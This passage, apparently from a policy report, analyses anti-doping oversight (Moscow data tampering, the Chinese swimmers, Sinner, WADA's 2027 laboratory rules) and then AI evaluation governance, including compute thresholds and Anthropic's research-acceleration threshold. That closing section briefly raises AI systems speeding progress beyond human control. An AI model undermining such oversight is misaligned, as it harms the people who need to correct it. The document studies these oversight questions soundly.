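The concealment continued after the laboratory had lost its accreditation. In 2018 WADA reinstated Russia's anti-doping agency on condition that the authorities hand over the Moscow laboratory's data. A whistleblower had already given WADA a copy of the database from 2015. When WADA compared this copy with the data it collected in January 2019, it found that someone had removed hundreds of suspicious screening results. Some of the changes dated from the weeks before the handover. Someone had also planted messages that seemed to incriminate Rodchenkov.

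In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed that the Russian authorities had altered the data. It barred Russia from competing under its own name and flag at the Olympics and world championships for two years, half the period WADA had wanted.

### What accreditation could have detected

Test samples would probably not have exposed the Moscow scheme. The chemists were good enough to find the drugs, and they hid the positive results. They knew a blind sample was a test, so they could report it correctly. They might have reported even a double-blind sample honestly, since it belonged to no athlete the ministry wanted to protect.

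Retesting ordinary negative samples in another country would have worked better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory analyses 10,000 samples a year, finds drugs in 100 and reports 60 of those as negative. If WADA picks 100 of the reported negatives at random and sends them to a competent laboratory, there is a 45 per cent chance that at least one is a hidden positive. With 500, the chance rises to 95 per cent. One mismatch might be an honest error, but several would be hard to explain that way.

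Under the 2021 standard, laboratories may dispose of negative samples after three months unless someone asks for longer storage, so WADA has to retest them before they are discarded. It can now take samples away for retesting, including anonymised ones as a routine quality check, and it can inspect laboratories without warning.

Even retesting would have missed the Sochi swaps, because the bottles contained clean urine. Investigators had to examine the bottle caps and the salt and DNA in the urine, and they knew to do this because Rodchenkov had described the method.

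The 2027 standard addresses the political control behind the scheme more directly. A laboratory may not be connected to a sports ministry and must control its own budget, staff and reporting. Employees who suspect the director of misconduct must report it straight to WADA. These rules are sensible, but a government willing to use its security service to open sealed bottles could also break them. People inside the system revealed most of what happened in Moscow, where WADA's inspectors had been seeing a laboratory prepared for their visits.

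### Rule-writer, accreditor and appellant

Many of these decisions lead back to WADA. *Public enough* (Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth, 2026) identifies five roles that the agency combines: making rules, giving advice, monitoring compliance, prosecuting or appealing cases, and taking decisions of its own. These roles overlapped in Juha Lallukka's growth hormone case, in which WADA set the limit, accredited the Helsinki laboratory that tested him, and brought the appeal that led to his ban.

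This gives WADA conflicting interests. If it finds that an accredited laboratory's method is unreliable, it may undermine convictions that it has defended or is still seeking. But it also has an interest in catching bad laboratories, since a scandal like the one in Moscow damages the whole system. The laboratories it suspended in 2016 included those in Beijing, Lisbon and Madrid as well as Rio, which suggests that it does not always protect laboratories it has accredited.

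The arrangement is more troubling when laboratory directors appear as witnesses. WADA requires laboratories to give expert evidence about their results when WADA or a hearing panel asks, but still bars them from giving such evidence directly to athletes or their lawyers, the kind of restriction Floyd Landis complained about. A laboratory that breaks WADA's code of ethics can lose its accreditation, and with it the right to test athletes' samples. Under the same code, witnesses should be independent and scientifically sound, and many no doubt are. But an athlete facing WADA on appeal can't get experts from most of the laboratories with the most expertise in the tests. The panel may then discount the experts the athlete does find for lacking practical experience, as WADA urged in Mario Vušković's case.

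One practical reason to keep the roles together is that few people understand these tests, so a separate accreditor would have to recruit many of the same scientists. The ISO certificate also provides an outside check, though the Moscow laboratory held one too. Laboratories can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, but only a laboratory has a reason to appeal against its own suspension. Nobody in that process represents the athletes when WADA decides to let a laboratory continue.

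Walsh and colleagues want WADA to apply a public interest test to its discretionary decisions and to explain its reasoning. For accreditation, the explanation alone would be an improvement. Under the 2027 standard, WADA must give a suspended laboratory its reasons, but it has to tell the public only that the laboratory is suspended, on what terms and for how long.

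## Positive findings closed, excused or settled, 2021 to 2027

When a competent laboratory reports an adverse finding, the anti-doping organisation still has to decide what to do with it. Most findings lead to a sanction, but between a fifth and a quarter end before a hearing, and the public rarely learns of those.

### How adverse findings end

WADA's *2020 Anti-Doping Rule Violation (ADRV) Report* (2023) gives the outcomes of 1,007 adverse findings. SwimSwam's *World Anti-Doping Agency Publishes 2019 Testing and Sanctions Study* gives the equivalent figures for the 2,701 findings of 2019. The 2019 figure for pending cases is the total minus the other categories.

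| Outcome | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation with a sanction | 1,535 (57%) | 672 (67%) |
| Closed for a medical reason | 297 (11%) | 113 (11%) |
| No case to answer | 274 (10%) | 138 (14%) |
| Athlete cleared in disciplinary proceedings | 49 (2%) | 4 (under 1%) |
| Pending | 546 (20%) | 80 (8%) |

Excluding pending cases, just over 70 per cent of findings became violations in both years. Very few athletes won once disciplinary proceedings had begun. In 2020 these led to 672 sanctions and four acquittals, and officials closed 251 cases before that stage. The pending cases probably include many of the most contested ones, so the final number of acquittals may be higher.

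Many of the early closures needed little judgement. Medical closures mostly involve athletes with an exemption. "No case to answer" covers permitted routes of administration such as an inhaler, departures from WADA's standards, and cases outside WADA's jurisdiction. More than half of these closures in 2020 (79) came from sports that have not signed the Code.

SwimSwam's *2023 Saw Significant Uptick in Positive Doping Cases As Testing Numbers Increased* gives larger totals for 2023, with 2,301 adverse findings and 2,005 sanctions. The sanctions appear to include cases without a positive test, so the ratio of the two totals, 87 per cent, may not be the share of findings that led to a sanction. Russia alone had 100 cases that came from investigations, most of them based on the Moscow laboratory's data.

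The International Testing Agency (ITA) handled 532 potential violations in 2024, according to the sports news site FrancsJeux (2025). It did not prosecute 181 of them, about a third, though some of these may not have involved a positive test.

Panels very rarely find that an athlete committed a violation but was not at fault at all. WADA reviewed roughly 3,000 cases a year between 2021 and 2024, and on average fewer than 19 a year ended that way.

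### The 23 swimmers

Around New Year 2021, China's best swimmers competed at a national meeting in Shijiazhuang. In March, the Beijing laboratory reported trimetazidine, a prescription heart drug, in samples from 23 of them. The drug may help the heart work harder, and WADA lists it among the more serious substances, for which a provisional suspension is mandatory.

The Chinese anti-doping agency, CHINADA, did not suspend anyone. Investigators from the Ministry of Public Security searched the kitchen of the hotel where the swimmers had stayed and found traces of trimetazidine in the extractor fan, on spice containers and in the drains. In June 2021 CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food and closed all 23 cases without charges. It informed WADA and the world swimming federation, both of which could have appealed.

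WADA's scientists and lawyers reviewed the file for several weeks. They could not visit the hotel because of pandemic restrictions, and they decided in July that they had no good grounds to challenge the explanation. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The New York Times and the German broadcaster ARD made the positive tests public in April 2024.

Twenty-three positives at one meeting are very unlikely to be 23 separate accidents, but they could come from either a shared kitchen or organised doping. WADA gave several reasons for thinking the kitchen was the more likely source. The concentrations were very low. The swimmers came from different regions and had different coaches, and swimmers at another hotel tested negative. Some swimmers who gave several samples switched between negative and positive, whereas traces of a deliberate dose should fade steadily.

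These are good reasons, and the last is probably the best. The weakest part of the explanation is the kitchen. The investigators searched it more than two months after the meeting, they worked for the Chinese state, and nobody has explained how a heart medicine got into the food.

CHINADA's legal conclusion that there was no violation was also odd. Under strict liability, contaminated food can spare a swimmer a ban, but it does not remove the violation. WADA could have appealed on this point alone, though it would have gained little except the disqualification of some results at a domestic meeting and, perhaps more importantly, publication of the cases.

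After the disclosure, WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud, to review its handling of the case. In reports in July and September 2024, he found no sign that WADA had favoured China and considered WADA's decision not to appeal reasonable. He criticised CHINADA for not following the required procedure, and WADA for not raising this with CHINADA. He had no mandate to establish how the drug reached the kitchen, so his approval of WADA's decision does not confirm the contamination theory.

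Other athletes who tested positive for the same drug, trimetazidine, received long bans. The Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva, who was 15 when she gave her sample, had a concentration only slightly above the highest among the swimmers. She blamed contamination from her grandfather's heart medicine but could not prove it, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) banned her for four years in January 2024. Four months later, CAS also banned two Ukrainian weightlifters, Ruslan Kozhakin and Bohdan Taranenko, for four years each over samples taken on the same day, according to the sports law site LawInSport.

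The difference is partly justified. A single positive test is almost no evidence that a kitchen was contaminated, but a cluster of positives, with negative results from another hotel, is much stronger evidence. The results at the under-17 World Cup in Mexico similarly made contaminated meat easy to believe. But Valieva had to persuade a panel in adversarial proceedings, while the swimmers' explanation only had to satisfy their own national agency and then pass a confidential review.

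### Article 7.8

Article 7.8 of the 2027 Code follows Cottier's recommendations, according to WADA. It applies when an organisation receives an adverse finding, the athlete has no exemption, and there is no apparent departure from the testing or laboratory rules. If the organisation nevertheless wants to drop the case, it must take these steps:

1. It notifies the athlete and imposes a provisional suspension if one is mandatory for that substance.
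2. It asks an Independent Review Expert for an opinion, with a copy to WADA and everyone else who could appeal.
3. The expert studies the file, may seek more information, and sends all of them a written opinion and recommendation on whether the circumstances justify leaving the normal process.
4. The organisation decides whether to continue or dismiss the case, and puts its decision in writing.
5. The other parties receive the decision and the expert's opinion, and can appeal directly to CAS.

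The expert only advises, so the organisation can dismiss a case the expert thinks it should pursue. If it dismisses a case against the expert's advice, or without asking for it, and CAS later finds a violation, it must repay the other side's costs and reasonable legal fees. WADA may also declare the organisation non-compliant with the Code.

These penalties depend on an appeal. In 2021 WADA and the swimming federation both had the right to appeal, and neither did. Article 7.8 would have given them an outside expert's opinion, which would have made an unconvincing closure harder to ignore. But if the expert had found the kitchen explanation plausible, the cases could have ended the same way.

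The earlier notice and suspension might have made more practical difference. Swimmers suspended in March, four months before the Olympics, would have had a strong reason to press for a quick and properly argued decision. Mandatory suspension can also hurt innocent athletes, because they have to stop competing even when the organisation already believes them. WADA has softened this by widening the grounds for lifting it, which now include a likely contaminated source, a likely finding of no fault, and the prospect that the suspension will outlast the ban the organisation is asking for.

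An organisation could try to avoid the expert by blaming the laboratory, since the article does not cover cases with an apparent departure from the rules. But this would require a specific technical claim that WADA could check, which is harder to make than a claim that something in a kitchen was contaminated.

WADA expects organisations to use the procedure very rarely. It gives the example of the early clenbuterol cases from Mexico and China, before laboratories could report small traces as atypical. Most contamination cases are supposed to go through the normal process, in which a panel can find a violation without fault. More than 600 athletes and athletes' commissions responded to WADA's consultation, and about four in five supported the independent review.

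The documents go to those who can appeal, but the article does not guarantee that the public will hear of a closed case. If an athlete is found, after a hearing and any appeal, to have committed no violation or to bear no fault, the organisation generally needs the athlete's consent to publish, unless the name is already public, there are consequences to enforce or there is another compelling reason. In 2026, before this rule took effect for no-fault cases, the International Testing Agency published a no-fault finding for a Colombian rider in *Cyclist German Gomez Becerra receives a finding of No Fault or negligence*.

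From 2027, organisations must also publish an anonymous annual list of their no-fault decisions, with the sport, the substance and whether anyone appealed. The list would apparently not include a closure like CHINADA's, because CHINADA found no violation. Adding Article 7.8 dismissals would be an easy improvement.

After the Chinese case, Cottier and a separate review for the swimming federation both recommended that organisations other than an athlete's own national agency do more of the testing, especially before major events. WADA also added an article meant to prevent national agencies from unduly restricting such tests.

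Every signatory to the Code must copy Article 7.8 into its rules word for word, but some may be late. Euronews' *WADA prepares for new Anti-Doping Code to take effect* (2026) reports that WADA's president, Witold Bańka, said less than a month before the new Code's start date that more than 60 countries had not finished preparing for it.

### Jannik Sinner

The Italian tennis player Jannik Sinner tested positive twice in March 2024 for clostebol, a steroid, at roughly a tenth of a nanogram per millilitre. He did not dispute either result. He said his physiotherapist had cut a finger, treated it with an Italian wound spray containing clostebol, and then massaged him with bare hands. Sinner's fitness trainer had bought the spray.

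Sinner was provisionally suspended twice, but each suspension lasted only a few days because he had an explanation ready that experts found plausible. He kept playing and became world number one in June. The case became public in August, when an independent tribunal ruled that he bore no fault or negligence. He lost only his ranking points and prize money from the California tournament where he had given the first sample.

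WADA accepted the massage explanation but appealed to CAS in September 2024, asking for a ban of one to two years. It argued that athletes are responsible for the people around them, which is the usual position under the Code. An athlete is at least as responsible for a trainer who brings a steroid spray on tour as for a spouse who spikes a drink. The tribunal had looked mainly at what Sinner himself knew and did, and on that view he was little to blame.

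WADA and Sinner settled two months before the hearing. He accepted a three-month ban from 9 February to 4 May 2025, which ended before the French Open, so he missed no Grand Slam tournament. WADA agreed that he had not intended to cheat, had gained no advantage and had not known about the spray.

A panel could not have imposed a three-month ban. Under the 2021 Code, the minimum penalty for an athlete with no significant fault was a reprimand if the source was a contaminated product, and a one-year ban otherwise. A spray that lists clostebol on its label is not contaminated, so CAS would have had to impose either no ban, if it found him without fault, or at least one year, if it found him even slightly at fault. The parties could settle on three months because the Code allowed WADA to agree a shorter ban with an athlete who admits the violation.

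The three-month ban that Jannik Sinner agreed with WADA may well have been the fairest result available. A year would have been harsh for contamination from a massage, and no ban would have weakened the rule that athletes answer for their entourage. The objection is that the case ended in a settlement, which nobody can appeal, so CAS never ruled on how much care an athlete must take to avoid contamination by a physiotherapist. As with Chris Froome's salbutamol case, later athletes can cite the outcome but will find very little reasoning behind it.

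### Contaminated sources and missing sources

The 2027 Code removes the gap that made the settlement necessary by replacing "contaminated product" with "contaminated source". According to WADA's *2027 Code & IS Update Process*, an early summary of the changes, the new term covers food and drink, environmental contamination, and contact with another person or something they have touched. A panel that accepts such an explanation and finds no significant fault can impose anything from a reprimand to a two-year ban. It could give a player in Sinner's position a three-month ban without a settlement, and would have to give its reasons.

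Bans vary widely, even when athletes prove where the substance came from. The Turkish weightlifter Hakan Sukru Kurnaz accepted a 22-month ban after showing that a steroid in his sample had come from a contaminated supplement, according to LawInSport. The Polish tennis player Iga Świątek accepted a one-month ban in 2024, after trimetazidine in her sample was traced to contaminated melatonin tablets. One reason for the leniency was that melatonin is a regulated medicine in Poland, so she had less cause for suspicion than someone buying a bodybuilding supplement.

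Athletes who never find the source of the banned substance can still get a four-year ban cut to two if they have reliable scientific evidence against intentional use. WADA's first draft reduced the ban only to three years and referred to "analytical" rather than "scientific" evidence.

For example, a runner might test negative on Tuesday and have 20 picograms of a steroid in her urine on Friday. If the smallest useful dose leaves at least 1,000 picograms for a week, she cannot have taken a useful dose before Tuesday or since. But proving this requires a test on Tuesday, which depends on luck, and an expert who can defend the figure of 1,000. For many drugs, nobody has published a study of how small doses leave the body.

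An athlete who shows that she did not dope on purpose but cannot identify the source is still banned for two years, while one who finds a contaminated jar may get a reprimand. WADA's reason is logical, because a panel cannot judge how careful she was without knowing what happened, and she may have been careless with a supplement. Minors and recreational athletes do not have to identify the source to get a shorter ban. For everyone else, the two-year minimum treats not knowing the source as a form of fault, which seems hard to justify when the evidence shows that an athlete did not dope on purpose.

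WADA accepts that contamination is a real problem but worries about excusing athletes who doped. It says that many of them also claim contamination, and that some panels have been too ready to believe them. A rule that excused every unexplained trace would also excuse athletes who dope in very small doses.

### Who can afford an explanation

Novak Djokovic said after Sinner's settlement that many players saw favouritism in it, and that a top player with the best lawyers seemed almost able to affect the outcome. Stefano Battaglino, another Italian player who had tested positive for clostebol, also blamed a massage, from a physiotherapist at a small tournament in Morocco, but could not prove it. CAS upheld his four-year ban in September 2024, the same month WADA appealed against Sinner's acquittal.

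Battaglino's evidence was weaker, so the two results do not prove favouritism. But Sinner's evidence was stronger partly because he employed the people who could explain what had happened, including when they bought the spray and how they used it. A player outside the top few hundred has no staff to ask, and a stranger who might have caused the positive test has good reason not to help, so better lawyers would not entirely have solved the problem.

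Sinner's fame may also have hurt him. WADA spent months seeking to ban him for what it agreed was an accident, and it might not have pursued an unknown player whom a tribunal had cleared.

Money matters more when an athlete has to decide whether to fight. From 2027 an athlete who promptly admits any violation and accepts the proposed ban gets a quarter off, a discount previously available only for bans of four years or more. Someone facing four years who cannot find the source can therefore accept three. The alternative is a hearing that ends in two years if the panel accepts the scientific evidence, and four if it doesn't. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected ban after a hearing is:

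4 − 2*p* years

This is less than three years only if *p* is above one half. An innocent athlete who thinks the chance is 30 per cent can expect a 3.4-year ban by fighting, and would also have to pay for experts, so has good reason to admit something that never happened. A richer athlete who can raise the chance to 60 per cent by commissioning a study should fight. About four in five athletes in WADA's consultation liked the discount. It spares guilty athletes and agencies a lot of pointless litigation, but it also makes an admission a less reliable sign of guilt.

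WADA has improved access to appeals. Michael Beloff, a British barrister, advised it on human rights and said that if WADA can take a case to CAS, every athlete must be able to as well. Under the 2027 Code, national-level athletes can appeal to CAS after their national appeal body has ruled, and athletes can also ask CAS to lift a provisional suspension. WADA concedes that this may strain the budgets of national agencies. It will also strain athletes' budgets, because another hearing is useful only to those who can pay for both a chemist and a lawyer.

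## Judgement left to laboratories by the 2027 standard

A laboratory makes several decisions about a urine sample before an anti-doping organisation has a finding to prosecute, close or settle. In the 2027 standard, WADA explicitly leaves some of these decisions to the laboratory, usually by writing that the laboratory "may" do something and listing conditions. The laboratory makes others because WADA has written no rule about them.

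Take a cyclist whose A sample seems to contain two drugs. One is a diuretic that she takes for high blood pressure, with an exemption. The other is a trace of a steroid. Her sample raises these decisions, in roughly this order:

| Decision | Article | Who decides | Record | Athlete's stated right to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a screening result is suspicious | 5.3.4.1.1 | Laboratory | The screen and two reviews of its data | None |
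| Whether to ask about an exemption | 5.3.4.1.3 c | Laboratory | The organisation's written instruction | None |
| Which drugs to confirm | 5.3.4.1.3 b | Laboratory and organisation | A note of the decision, recommended but not compulsory | None |
| Whether to repeat a confirmation | 5.3.4.1.3 d | Laboratory | Every repeat, with reasons | The reasons |
| Whether the data support a finding | 5.3.6.1 b, d | At least two certifying scientists | The review, and reasons for any rejection | The data and the conclusions |
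| Whether to get a second opinion | 5.3.6.1 c | Laboratory, unless WADA requires one | The written request and opinion | None |

WADA can review any of these decisions when it inspects a laboratory, and a hearing panel can examine those behind a contested finding. The cyclist depends on the laboratory's document package, a set of records supporting the result. The laboratory sends the package only to WADA or the organisation handling the case, normally within 15 days of a request, so she must get it from one of them. A separate technical document sets most of the contents, and a package may include more than the table shows.

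### What counts as suspicious

Each laboratory decides how strong a screening signal must be to trigger a confirmation. It must base this criterion on its own validation experiments, which measure how well the method detects a drug. A single criterion for every laboratory would be hard to write, because laboratories use different instruments and prepare urine in different ways.

In an invented example, 40 of 10,000 samples contain a small amount of the steroid. A sensitive criterion flags 240 samples, including 39 of the 40. A stricter one flags 60, including 30 of the 40. The laboratory with the stricter criterion runs 180 fewer confirmations but misses nine more users. The sensitive criterion poses little risk to clean athletes, since the confirmation should clear them.

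Two people must independently review all the screening data, but they apply the laboratory's own criterion. Nobody is likely to dispute a negative result, and a laboratory doesn't have to produce a document package for one unless a hearing body or disciplinary panel asks. WADA, the organisation or the laboratory can re-examine old screening data.

The 2027 standard gives laboratories more freedom over drugs with a threshold. Under the 2021 standard, WADA normally required a confirmation whenever the screening estimate exceeded the threshold, even if it was below the decision limit. For salbutamol, an estimate of 1,100 nanograms per millilitre, which lies between the two, would normally have required one. From 2027 a laboratory "may" confirm such a result if its validation data support doing so, for instance because its screen tends to underestimate. It must do so only if WADA or the organisation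 requires it. The change saves work on samples that would mostly end up negative, but some athletes who are over the threshold may miss the follow-up testing that a confirmed measurement would have prompted.

### Which drugs to confirm

The laboratory may ask the organisation whether the cyclist has an exemption for the diuretic. If it asks and learns that she has one, it will probably report the diuretic as negative. If it doesn't ask, it confirms the drug and reports an adverse finding, which the organisation then closes for a medical reason. The urine and the exemption are the same in both cases, so the share of findings that end in medical closures must depend partly on how often laboratories ask.

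WADA has extended the list of drugs that laboratories may ask about. The 2021 list covered common medicines such as diuretics, beta-blockers and glucocorticoids. The new list adds narcotics, two hormone drugs when the athlete is a woman, and anything the athlete declared on the doping control form. Asking is compulsory only if the laboratory has agreed in advance, or if it would have to send the urine elsewhere because it has no accredited confirmation method.

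If a sample has too little urine to confirm every suspected drug, the laboratory must confirm as many as it reasonably can. It should start with those that could bring the longest bans, so a steroid would come before a diuretic. It may consider cost, but not as the main criterion. In 2021 WADA required laboratories to consult the anti-doping organisation about this choice and to document it. The 2027 text only recommends both steps, but if a laboratory does consult the organisation, the organisation must answer in writing within seven days.

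The choice can be hard to undo. Once an organisation has charged an athlete over one drug, nobody can use further analysis of that sample against the athlete until the case ends, unless the athlete consents or a hearing body approves. An organisation that wanted to protect someone could ask for the less serious drug first. A written record of the choice would be the best evidence of this, which is a good reason to have kept the record compulsory.

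### Repeating a confirmation

As with a B sample, the laboratory may repeat the steroid confirmation if a control sample fails, another compound overlaps with the steroid's signal or the result is inconclusive. The new result replaces the old one, and WADA sets no maximum number of repeats. The laboratory may analyse the sample as often as it likes until it reports a result, after which it needs permission from WADA or the organisation to analyse it again.

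A failed control is a fairly objective reason to repeat a test. "Inconclusive" is less so, and WADA doesn't define it. Suppose that one run on a difficult but clean sample has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. If the laboratory accepts a positive straight away, but calls anything else inconclusive and tries up to three times, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14 per cent

That assumes that the runs are independent and that the analysts use "inconclusive" only in one direction. They could do so without intending to, since someone who expects a positive may find a weak signal easier to doubt when it points to a negative.

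WADA has added a useful safeguard against this. From 2027 a laboratory's written procedures must describe the reasons that may lead it to repeat the A confirmation, and the document package must include them. In 2021 WADA required only a record of each repeat. The new article doesn't mention the cancelled measurements, which the cyclist's expert would need to judge whether the first run was really inconclusive.

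The 2027 standard also makes repeats a weaker check. Under the 2021 standard, each repeat of an A confirmation needed a new portion of urine from the bottle. A laboratory may now reuse the previous portion, and has to take a new one only if the previous one has run out. This saves urine, but if steroid from another sample splashed into the first portion, a repeat on that portion will detect it again.

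### Two scientists and a second opinion

At least two certifying scientists, the staff who vouch for a laboratory's results, must independently review the steroid result before the laboratory reports it. They need a science degree, suitable training and experience (typically three years or more), and advanced knowledge of WADA's technical rules. They check the custody records, the link between the laboratory's code and the bottle, the control samples, and the data from both screening and confirmation.

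They must also look for significant information that would "cast doubt on or refute" the finding. WADA suggests considering contamination, false signals from the instrument, natural production at low levels, spoilage by microbes, and permitted drugs that leave the same breakdown products. Diane Modahl's case involved spoilage, and the early nandrolone cases involved natural production. A laboratory that follows this list might now stop such a case before the athlete hears of it.

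Laboratories must still judge how much doubt is too much. WADA doesn't explain what makes a review independent, such as whether the second scientist may see the first one's conclusion, or what happens if the two disagree. The laboratory must record why the scientists rejected a confirmed result, but when they consider a doubt and dismiss it, the laboratory has to record only that they reviewed and approved the analysis. This difference makes some sense after the Moscow laboratory hid positives, but an athlete challenging a finding would benefit most from knowing which doubts the scientists considered and why they dismissed them.

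The new list omits the 2021 check of whether the data agreed with the method's validation results, including its measurement uncertainty. This was close to the central question in the case of the hammer throwers Devyatovskiy and Tsikhan, whose A and B results differed by more than the Beijing laboratory's stated uncertainty. Certifying scientists still have a general duty to review validation results, so WADA may have considered the separate item redundant, but it was a helpful reminder to make the comparison for each positive sample.

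If the scientists are unsure, the laboratory may ask for a second opinion, for example on a drug that nobody has detected before. It must get one for some methods, including the test for EPO. Since January 2026, WADA has also required a second opinion before any adverse or atypical finding from the test for transfusions of someone else's blood, in which an instrument sorts red cells by the markers on their surface.

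The 2027 standard is more specific about who may give the opinion. The person must be either a member of WADA's working group for that test or a certifying scientist for the method who has their laboratory director's approval. An outside academic such as David Chen, the chemist who testified for Peter Bol and Mario Vušković, would not normally qualify. With other methods, as with the EPO test, both readers could therefore make the same mistake.

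The general rules on second opinions neither require the laboratory to follow the advice nor stop it from asking someone else after an unwelcome answer. The laboratory must keep every opinion it receives with the sample's records, so WADA could find out if it ignored the advice or asked someone else. The athlete could find out only if the document package includes the opinions or a panel orders their release.

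### Where WADA has written no rule

When WADA expressly gives laboratories a power, it usually sets a condition or requires a record, so an athlete can check whether the laboratory complied. Where WADA has written no rule, a poor judgement about an inconclusive signal may not count as a departure that the athlete can rely on under Article 3.2 of the Code. Article 1.1.1 of the standard makes a challenge harder, because following WADA's requirements is "sufficient to conclude" that the laboratory performed its procedures properly. The athlete then has to persuade a panel that the laboratory's conclusion was wrong.

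WADA could not remove all this judgement by writing more rules, because nobody can list every compound that might interfere with a steroid's signal. But it can require laboratories to record what their staff did, and the 2027 standard is fairly strong on this. Each step must be traceable to a member of staff. Software must prevent changes to data and results unless it logs who made the change, when and why, and keeps the original. The articles on confirmation still contain no rule about where to mark the edges of a peak, which the technicians in Floyd Landis's case did by hand. But if moving an edge counts as changing the data, which seems the natural reading, the software must now log it.

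Such a log helps an athlete only if someone discloses it. WADA can demand a laboratory's operating procedures and must keep them confidential, but the articles on records and reporting give athletes no such right. A laboratory also does not have to hand over its validation studies for a method within its accreditation. The hammer throwers asked for such studies and never received them. WADA's approach is reasonable if the accreditation inspectors examined the studies carefully, but an athlete has to trust that they did.

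The cyclist would probably most want to know how much steroid was in her urine, because a tiny amount would support an argument about contamination. The steroid has no threshold, so the laboratory doesn't normally report a concentration. WADA or the organisation can ask for an estimate, and from 2027 the laboratory must give one where possible, whereas in 2021 WADA only recommended it. The laboratory must warn that it has not validated the method for measuring amounts, so a contamination case can depend on an unvalidated estimate.

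### One-sided rules

Some of WADA's rules limit how far an athlete can rely on a mistake or a favourable result. Under Article 5.3.4.1.1, irregularities in the screening do not invalidate a finding that the confirmation adequately establishes, presumably because the confirmation starts again with a fresh portion of the sample. If leftover steroid in the screening instrument caused the cyclist's suspicious result, a sound confirmation should come back negative. This reasoning is weaker for a problem that affects both analyses, such as contamination of the A bottle. The certifying scientists must also review the screening data, so they could still treat an irregularity as a reason for doubt.

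Under Article 5.3.4.1.4, the cyclist may watch the laboratory open her B sample but has no part in interpreting the data, a restriction the 2021 text did not state. The 2021 text gave athletes a reasonable opportunity to watch the later steps as long as they did not get in the way, but they now need the director's approval. WADA gives no reason in the article. A good reason would be to let analysts apply the criteria without a lawyer arguing beside them. The drawback is that the athlete's expert sees the data only after the laboratory has committed to a conclusion.

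Article 5.3.4.3 prevents an athlete from using a negative test of hair, nails or saliva to counter a positive urine or blood test. WADA does not explain this rule either, but the science supports it, because a single small dose can be detectable in urine but not in hair. The cyclist could presumably still offer a clean hair test as evidence that she had not used the steroid regularly, since that concerns her intent and not whether the drug was in her urine. The article doesn't prevent an organisation from using a positive hair test against her. This difference in treatment is partly justified, because a reliable positive shows that the drug was there, while a negative may mean only that the amount was too small to find.

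## AI tests with consequences attached, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have no binding laboratory standard like WADA's, and they design and run most of the important tests on their own models. Even so, governments and companies have begun to attach consequences to the results. In each of the main schemes, though, someone has to make a further decision before a model is held back.

### A trigger based on computing power

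The most automatic trigger is in the European Union's AI Act, and it doesn't involve testing the model at all. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A developer can estimate the total in advance. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that gives:

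6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The developer of this model would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the developer may argue in the notice that the model, despite crossing the threshold, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

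The consequence is mainly more work for the developer, which must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but that takes a separate decision. The presumption is workable because computation is easy to count. But computation is a rough guide to a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount.

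The United States has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. Neither deadline sets a level of ability at which a company would have to stop.

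### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers write the policies that contain most capability thresholds, the stated levels of AI ability at which someone must act. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, keeps a list of these policies, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI (METR's *Updates*). METR tests some models before release, but the developer normally decides whether a model has reached a threshold.

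Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders may reject. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, came closer to an automatic halt. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But it could withdraw that promise, and it substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) acknowledged a move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out, however, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key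 commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is the best current example of how much judgement can go into a number. The concern is that AI systems that help build their successors could speed up progress until people can no longer follow or control it. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

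*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate.

Anthropic has to work out that baseline. It compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to bring even more acceleration. A forecast of the doubling is enough, because the threshold applies to a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

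Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Some progress comes from using more computation in training, so for better methods alone to double the overall pace, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation stays the same, research output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelvefold. If Anthropic had set the threshold at doubled productivity, it would probably have crossed it some time ago.

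### What METR found and what Anthropic redacted

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR reviewed Anthropic's case several times that year. In May, it replied that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative (METR, 2026). METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests.

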